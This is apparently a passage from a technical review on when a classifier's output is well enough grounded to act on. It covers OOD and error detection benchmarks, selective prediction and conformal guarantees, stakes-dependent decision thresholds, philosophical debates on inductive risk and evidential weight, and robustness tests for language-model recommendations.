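Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested whether scores designed for OOD detection can find a classifier's errors under covariate shift. They used 77 altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. Most had corruptions such as noise or fog, while the others contained drawings and other renditions, or photographs that classifiers find hard. All the images had a correct label among the classes. These are the average AUROCs for separating wrong predictions from correct ones:

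| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Energy | 77.4% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| ViM | 70.7% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| CANARY | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

Confidence did better than every OOD score in the table except CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, which includes confidence. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on ViT-B/16, so it tended to rate wrong predictions as more typical than correct ones. Yet it was the best method for detecting new classes on a pretrained vision transformer in the NINCO results described earlier. The two studies may have used different versions of the network, but the contrast shows that success at one task does not guarantee success at the other.

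Shin and Kim attribute these results to the features mostly encoding what separates the classes, since training arranges them that way. A distance computed from all the features therefore largely repeats what confidence already measures. To avoid this, they removed the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images varied most. They then measured the distance between what remained of an image's features and the same part for those training images in the predicted class. CANARY combines this distance with confidence.

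The gain was largest where confidence worked worst, but it never exceeded one percentage point in the table. The method's main advantage is that it rarely does harm. On five networks, it matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 tests by the paper's main measure. It still misses a wrong prediction if the image's features are entirely typical of the wrong class, as when a photo of a fox produces the features of an ordinary dog.

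Extra information can also make error detection worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested how well different scores detected its errors on ordinary test images. Confidence reached an AUROC of 92.3%, and the distance from an image's features to the average for the predicted class reached 82.2%. A model combining this distance with confidence and entropy reached only 88.1%. The experiment used one training run and a simpler distance than Mahalanobis, so it is weak evidence about feature scores in general. But it is consistent with Shin and Kim's finding that confidence is a strong baseline for detecting errors.

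*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different use for the internal features. A runway image may be plausible, and the system's output may look normal, even though the network has not picked up the parts of the scene that its position estimate relies on. The proposed monitor checks whether the corresponding features are active and discards the estimate if they are not. The paper calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope" and defines the term by missing features, whereas Guérin and colleagues define it by wrong answers.

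### Guarantees for a classifier that may decline

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only if a score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A developer can use labelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used to choose a threshold that keeps selective risk below a limit.

Gogulapati used a standard method to do this with 1,000 calibration images kept apart from the training data. For each candidate threshold, the method counts how many images the classifier would answer and how many of those answers are wrong, then computes an upper bound on the true error rate. Among the thresholds whose bound is at most 5%, it picks the one with the highest coverage. The bounds had to hold for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of calibration images at once, with 95% confidence.

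This requires a lot of data. If the classifier answers m calibration images without a single mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is

1 − (0.05 / 315)^(1/m).

With 100 answers and no errors, the bound is 8.4%, and it falls to 5% only with 171. With 250 calibration images, a threshold therefore has to accept at least 171 of them with no errors, or at least 220 with one error, to meet the target. Two errors are too many even if it accepts all 250. No threshold on the feature distance met the target with 250 images. With 1,000, a threshold on entropy did, and the classifier then answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong, compared with 7.1% when it had to answer every image.

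The guarantee holds only if later inputs come from the same source as the calibration images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that would withhold all its wrong answers before withholding any correct ones. Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration on CIFAR-100 but did not bring the classifier closer to this ideal, presumably because it hardly changes the order of the confidence scores.

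The paper also tested a cancer classifier on images from a new hospital, and ran tests on simulated shifts of a simple dataset. The gap to the ideal grew as the shifts became more severe, and the classifiers became, in the paper's words, "over-confidently wrong". It recommends combining selective prediction with a better ranking of errors or a way to detect shifts. Detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore helps even when the goal is to catch errors, because it can show that a guarantee based on earlier data may no longer hold.

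## When is the basis of a claim good enough to act on?

Whether the basis of a claim is good enough to act on depends on how probable the claim is and how harmful a mistake would be. A 5% error rate may be fine for sorting holiday photographs but not for choosing medicines.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier labels a photograph "dog", and the label is right with probability p. Compared with doing nothing, acting on the label gains B if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. On average, acting gains

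pB − (1 − p)L.

This is positive, so that acting beats doing nothing, if

p > L / (L + B).

Let p, the probability that the label is correct, be 0.9. If the user only wants to file the picture in the right album, a wrong label may do about as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold is then 0.5, and the user should act. But suppose the user is choosing a flea treatment containing permethrin, which is safe for dogs but can kill cats. If the loss L from a wrong label is 99 times the benefit B from a correct one, the threshold is 0.99 and the user should not act. If B is 1, the average loss from acting would be 9.

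The user could also ask a person to check the photograph. If the check always finds the right answer, and the effort it takes is measured as C in the same units as B, the average gain is pB − C. For the flea treatment, the check is worthwhile if C is below 0.9, because the user would otherwise do nothing. For the album, acting without a check already gains 0.8 on average, so the check is worthwhile only if C is below 0.1.

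A novelty score doesn't measure how likely a label is to be right or how much is at stake if it is wrong. A photograph of an animal has the same Mahalanobis distance whether the user is filing the photograph or treating the animal. With enough labelled examples, a developer could work out how often the network's labels are right at each distance, but the user would still have to judge how much an error matters. The usual threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, regardless of the consequences of an error.

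### Who should weigh the cost of a mistake?

Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

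Rudner argued that scientists must judge whether the evidence is good enough even if they only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. His reason was that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the objection. Suppose tests on a sample make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be enough to inoculate pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis does not specify who will get the vaccine, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit both the vet and the doctor. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should give the vet and the doctor the same probability and let each decide based on what is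 at stake.

Jeffrey also denied that scientists have to accept hypotheses about probabilities, but he considered Rudner's reply one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He admitted that textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving them a probability. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

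Jeffrey's point applies to detectors. Flagging an image is a decision to reject it, and no single threshold can suit both the album and the flea treatment. A developer could publish the scores instead, but users would need a probability to apply the rule above. Rudner's reply also applies, because a developer who reports that labels are right 90% of the time has judged that there were enough test data and that they were similar enough to the images users will submit. How carefully the developer should check this depends on what people will do with the figure.

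### Do the stakes change what a person knows?

Some philosophers go further and argue that the stakes affect whether a person knows something at all. *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (Fantl and McGrath, 2002) compares two travellers in Boston who hear a stranger say that the next train stops in Foxboro. The first is going to Providence and hardly cares where the train stops. The second will lose her career unless she reaches Foxboro, and she has a ticket for a later train that would get her there just in time. Intuitively, the first traveller knows that the train stops in Foxboro, while the second ought to check before boarding.

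Fantl and McGrath support their intuition with an argument. Suppose the second traveller did know that the train stops in Foxboro. She also knows that if it does, boarding is the best thing she can do. She could then conclude that boarding is best, and it would be rational to board without checking. But it isn't rational, so she doesn't know that the train stops there. Both travellers have the same evidence, so the difference in what they know must come from the stakes. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment, and Jason Stanley defended a version of it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005).

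Evidentialists hold that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified, and they explain the two cases differently. Richard Foley separates rational belief from responsible belief and holds that only the standards for responsible belief rise with the importance of the question. Keith Lehrer suggests that the second traveller may know where the train stops, although it would be inappropriate for her to say so with so much at stake. *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* replies that believing something outright requires enough confidence to be willing to act on it. Higher stakes can then stop a person from believing something even though the evidence for it is just as strong.

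None of these replies implies that the second traveller should board without checking. Suppose the stranger has a 95% chance of being right, and boarding the wrong train would be 99 times as bad for the traveller as arriving early would be good. She would need that chance to be at least 99%, so she should not board yet. The rule gives this answer whether or not she counts as knowing where the train stops.

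### How much evidence is behind a probability?

Two claims can be equally probable on very different amounts of evidence. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight.

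His example uses two urns of black and white balls. The first holds equal numbers of each colour, and the second holds them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is 50% for both, but the argument for this figure has more weight for the first urn.

The threshold rule treats a single bet on either urn the same way. Keynes found it hard to think of a clear case in which weight should affect a decision, and doubted that the idea had much practical significance. He suggested that the best action is often to gather more evidence, but he saw no clear principle for when to stop.

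Weight can affect the value of gathering more evidence before acting. Suppose a bet on white wins 2 or loses 3. The bet is justified only if the probability of white is above 60%, and for both urns it is 50%. Now let the player draw one ball and put it back before deciding. For the first urn, the probability stays at 50% whatever the colour. For the second, if every proportion was equally likely initially, a white ball raises the probability to two thirds, and the bet then gains 1/3 on average. A white ball is drawn half the time, and otherwise the player declines the bet, so seeing one ball is worth 1/6 for the second urn and nothing for the first.

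The epistemic uncertainty that ensembles estimate is related to Keynes's weight of argument, but weight has no accepted formula. In *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, Peden (2018) defends measuring it by how imprecise the probability is.

A novelty score also resembles weight, because it roughly indicates how much training data was similar to the input. But evidence adds weight only if it is relevant to the claim, and thousands of similar examples can be irrelevant to the user's question.

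### Familiar inputs and open questions

*Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho et al., 2026) describes a sensor that measures the square of a quantity x, with some random noise. A reading of 4 fits x = 2 and x = −2 equally well. If the training data contained thousands of readings near 4, a novelty detector would accept another one, but the reading would not show whether x is positive. A larger network or more readings wouldn't help, because both values produce the same readings.

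Their general test is whether a claim has the same truth value in all the situations that the sensor cannot tell apart. The claim that x is more than 1 away from zero passes, but the claim that x is positive fails. Similarly, an ordinary photograph of a Labrador cannot show whether the dog has had its rabies vaccine.

Conversely, a new question can have a well-supported answer. Perhaps nobody has ever added 48,271 and 96,354, but anyone who carries correctly will get 144,625. We can trust this answer because the method works for all whole numbers, whether or not anyone has seen a similar sum.

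Rocha and colleagues built a version of this case where they could measure both novelty and error. They generated 1,200 training points from the function sin(x² + y²) at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. The task was to predict its value at distances between 2.2 and 4. A search through possible formulas found the right one from the training points alone.

The sine function repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. At a distance of 3, x² + y² is 9, and subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72. This corresponds to a distance of 1.65, which is inside the training range, so the training data already contain the answer for a distance of 3. At a distance of 2.4, x² + y² is 5.76, and adding or subtracting whole repeats never brings it into the training range. The training data therefore don't determine the answer at 2.4, although it is much closer to the training points than 3 is.

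By this reckoning, the data settled 56.3% of the distant points. Rocha and colleagues compared both groups using the distance to the nearest training point and the disagreement within an ensemble of six networks:

| Distant points | Mean distance to nearest training point | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by the data | 1.16 | 0.78 | 4.43 |
| Left open | 0.82 | 0.57 | 4.21 |

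Both warning signs were stronger at the points that the data settled, where the formula's error was practically zero. A detector based on either sign would therefore tend to withhold the formula's accurate answers first. The ensemble's answers were useless on both groups of points, given that the function stays between −1 and 1, so an alarm about them would have been justified at any of these points.

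How much the training data determine therefore depends on which functions we consider. If the function could be any smooth curve, the training points would barely constrain its value at a distance of 3. If it must depend only on x² + y² and repeat every 2π in that quantity, they determine its value there. If it must be sin(x² + y²), they determine its value at every distant point, including the 43.7% counted as open.

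Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model can identify where its predictions are correct only if it uses the correct underlying rule. Their experiment gives limited support for such a broad claim. Infinitely many functions match the training points and differ further out, so the choice of formula also depends on a preference for simple ones. The search for a formula succeeded because sine was among the operations it could use. Without sine, it returned a wrong formula with no warning, although the poorer fit to the training points could have revealed the mistake. Image classifiers cannot use this approach directly because nobody has a formula for whether a picture shows a dog.

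### When a guarantee no longer applies

Most image classifiers have no proven rule behind their answers. The main reason to trust them is that they did well on similar images. Detectors are most useful in such cases, because those earlier results may not be a reason to trust the answer when an input is unlike those images.

Conformal prediction shows exactly what such a reason depends on. It gives each input a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. For a guarantee of 90% with 19 labelled calibration photographs, the steps are:

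1. For each calibration photograph, subtract the probability the classifier gave to the correct label from 1.
2. Sort the 19 results and call the 18th smallest q.
3. For a new photograph, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, the same quantity computed for its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined order. It is among the lowest 18 at least 90% of the time, and in those cases the set includes the correct label. The argument works even for a bad classifier, which gets larger sets. Formally, it requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable.

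Suppose q is 0.6, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 40%. A photograph that gets 55% for "cat" and 45% for "dog" receives both labels. One that gets 95% for "cat" receives only "cat", and so does the aeroplane from the first section. The guarantee does not cover the aeroplane, because all the calibration photographs showed cats or dogs. Some versions can return an empty set. The one in *Cautious Deep Learning* does so for images that resemble none of the known classes.

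The guarantee is also an average over inputs. If 80% of the photographs were taken by day, the sets could contain the correct label 98% of the time by day and only 58% at night, and the average would still be 90%. A user who photographs animals only at night would get the 58% rate, even though every picture came from a familiar kind of scene.

An alarm can therefore remove a reason for relying on a calibrated figure, but silence cannot supply one. The 10,000 inputs in the previous section show how large the two effects can be. The detector there caught 80% of OOD inputs and flagged 5% of familiar ones, and the classifier got 5% of familiar inputs wrong. These are the chances that its label is correct:

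| | 1% of inputs are OOD | 50% of inputs are OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Any input | 94.1% | 47.5% |
| Not flagged | 94.8% | 78.5% |
| Flagged | 81.8% | 5.6% |

When 1% of inputs are OOD, the probability that a label is correct rises by less than one percentage point if the detector doesn't flag the input, and falls by about twelve if it does. The flag changes what the user should do only if the threshold for acting lies between 81.8% and 94.8%, which means that the harm from a mistake is between about 4.5 and 18 times the benefit of a correct label. The user should therefore act on every label for the album, flagged or not, and on none for the flea treatment.

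If half the inputs are OOD, the labels on unflagged inputs are right only 78.5% of the time, but a user who did not know about the change would still assume 94.8%. However, the detector would flag 42.5% of all inputs instead of 5.75%. A sudden rise in flags is good evidence that the source of the images has changed, and the user can then stop relying on the old figures and collect new labelled examples. This works even if the detector is too unreliable to judge single images, provided that it responds to the kind of change that occurred. A steady flag rate does not show that accuracy has not fallen, because the detector often flags inputs that the network labels correctly and misses ones that it mislabels.

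### Checking whether the evidence bears on the claim

Some researchers have recently tried to assess the grounds for an answer directly. Jiao and colleagues turned their test for open questions into a system that checks each claim separately. It rejects a claim if it can prove that the sensors cannot settle it, even in principle. It certifies a claim if the sensors can settle it and the current readings support it strongly enough. It leaves all other claims unresolved, so it does not reject a claim merely because a proof is missing.

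In computer-generated examples, the system separated these conditions as intended. Removing sensor channels cut the types of claim that the sensors could settle from 12 to 6 and then to 3, and restoring the channels brought back all 12. Adding noise made the readings less informative but left the number at 12. In another test, the sensors could not settle any of 7,500 claims, and the system rejected them all, including 1,331 that the readings appeared to support strongly. Jiao and colleagues designed this test to produce claims like these 1,331, so the count does not show how common they are in practice.

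Results outside these controlled examples were poor. In 40 simulated houses, where the system had to identify objects from rendered images and other sensor data, it certified nothing. On recordings from self-driving cars, a simpler rule accepted claims about nearby objects only if the laser scanner had a complete set of recent readings. Of the claims it accepted, 98.2% were wrong, compared with 97.1% when the same number were selected by confidence alone. Both rates are high partly because the test included many low-quality detections that a working system would discard.

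The scanner rule did not help because a working scanner can return complete readings that still don't support a particular claim about a particular car. The stricter test needs an exact description of how situations produce sensor readings, which is rarely available for cameras and real scenes.

The experiments also used a fixed standard for strong support. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio had to exceed 1, so the readings had to be more than about 2.7 times as probable if the claim was true as if it was false. Starting from even odds, a claim that just meets this standard has a 73% probability of being true. That is enough for the album but far too low for the flea treatment, so a user would still have to set the standard according to the stakes.

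### Testing a recommendation by changing the question

Many questions that people put to language models have no answer that anyone can look up, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for students. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose to assess such a recommendation by how widely it holds. They ask a model to choose between two options, then see whether its choice survives four kinds of test. If the original question is about managers, for example, the tests are:

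| Test | Example | Grade if the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | ask it ten more times | No Warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | swap the order of the options | No Warrant |
| Narrow it | ask about HR managers | Conditional Warrant |
| Widen it or move to a related case | ask about all employees | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation's grade depends on the first test it fails, and a recommendation that passes all four gets Strong Warrant. The grade also indicates what to check next. With Conditional Warrant, the user should find out which narrower case applies, because the recommendation might be right for most managers but wrong for HR managers. A change in the last test only shows where the recommendation stops applying, and does not count against it for the original question.

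Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven models, and the grades varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three OpenAI models, got No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got No Warrant on 81 and Strong Warrant on 15.

No correct answers were available to compare the grades with, so the evidence is indirect. People tended to agree more on questions where the recommendation had a higher grade. The rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.15, which was not statistically significant. The pattern remained after adjusting for how long people took to answer, so it probably does not just reflect how hard the questions were.

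Experts wrote or checked another 40 questions, with ten intended for each grade. For all six models, the average grade from the tests rose or stayed level as the intended grade rose. The tests gave exactly the intended grade for 30% to 60% of the questions, depending on the model, compared with 25% if every question had received the same grade. Where the experts had identified a better option, the models chose it in every case graded above No Warrant. This is the most direct evidence that the tests help show whether a recommendation is right, but it covers only 30 questions.

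The grades also differ from the models' stated confidence. Two models were 100% confident about whether a musician should prefer selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but they changed their choice when asked again or when the question was reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its choice passed every test.

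A stable answer can still be wrong. A model with a fixed bias towards one brand of laptop would recommend it under every wording and for every kind of student, and the recommendation would get Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn this grade for everything, and that repeating the tests would not reveal the problem. They suggest first trying a model on varied questions to see whether nearly everything gets the same grade. The multimodal models in an earlier section failed in a similar way when they repeatedly gave the same answer about an image unrelated to the question.

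The tests can also miss a case in which the recommendation fails. The main procedure generates eight narrower versions of each question. Even if these were a random sample of all reasonable versions, a choice that stayed the same in all eight could still change in up to 31% of reasonable versions, at 95% confidence. Another language model writes the versions, so they may also leave out the cases that matter most to a particular organisation. Vardi and Sedoc recommend letting people who know the field add versions of their own.

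The grades are not meant as a rule for action. A grade that is enough for a low-stakes decision that is easy to reverse might not be enough for a high-stakes one that is hard to undo. Applying the threshold rule would require knowing how often recommendations with each grade turn out to be right. That is difficult to measure because many of the decisions the method is meant for have no agreed right answer.
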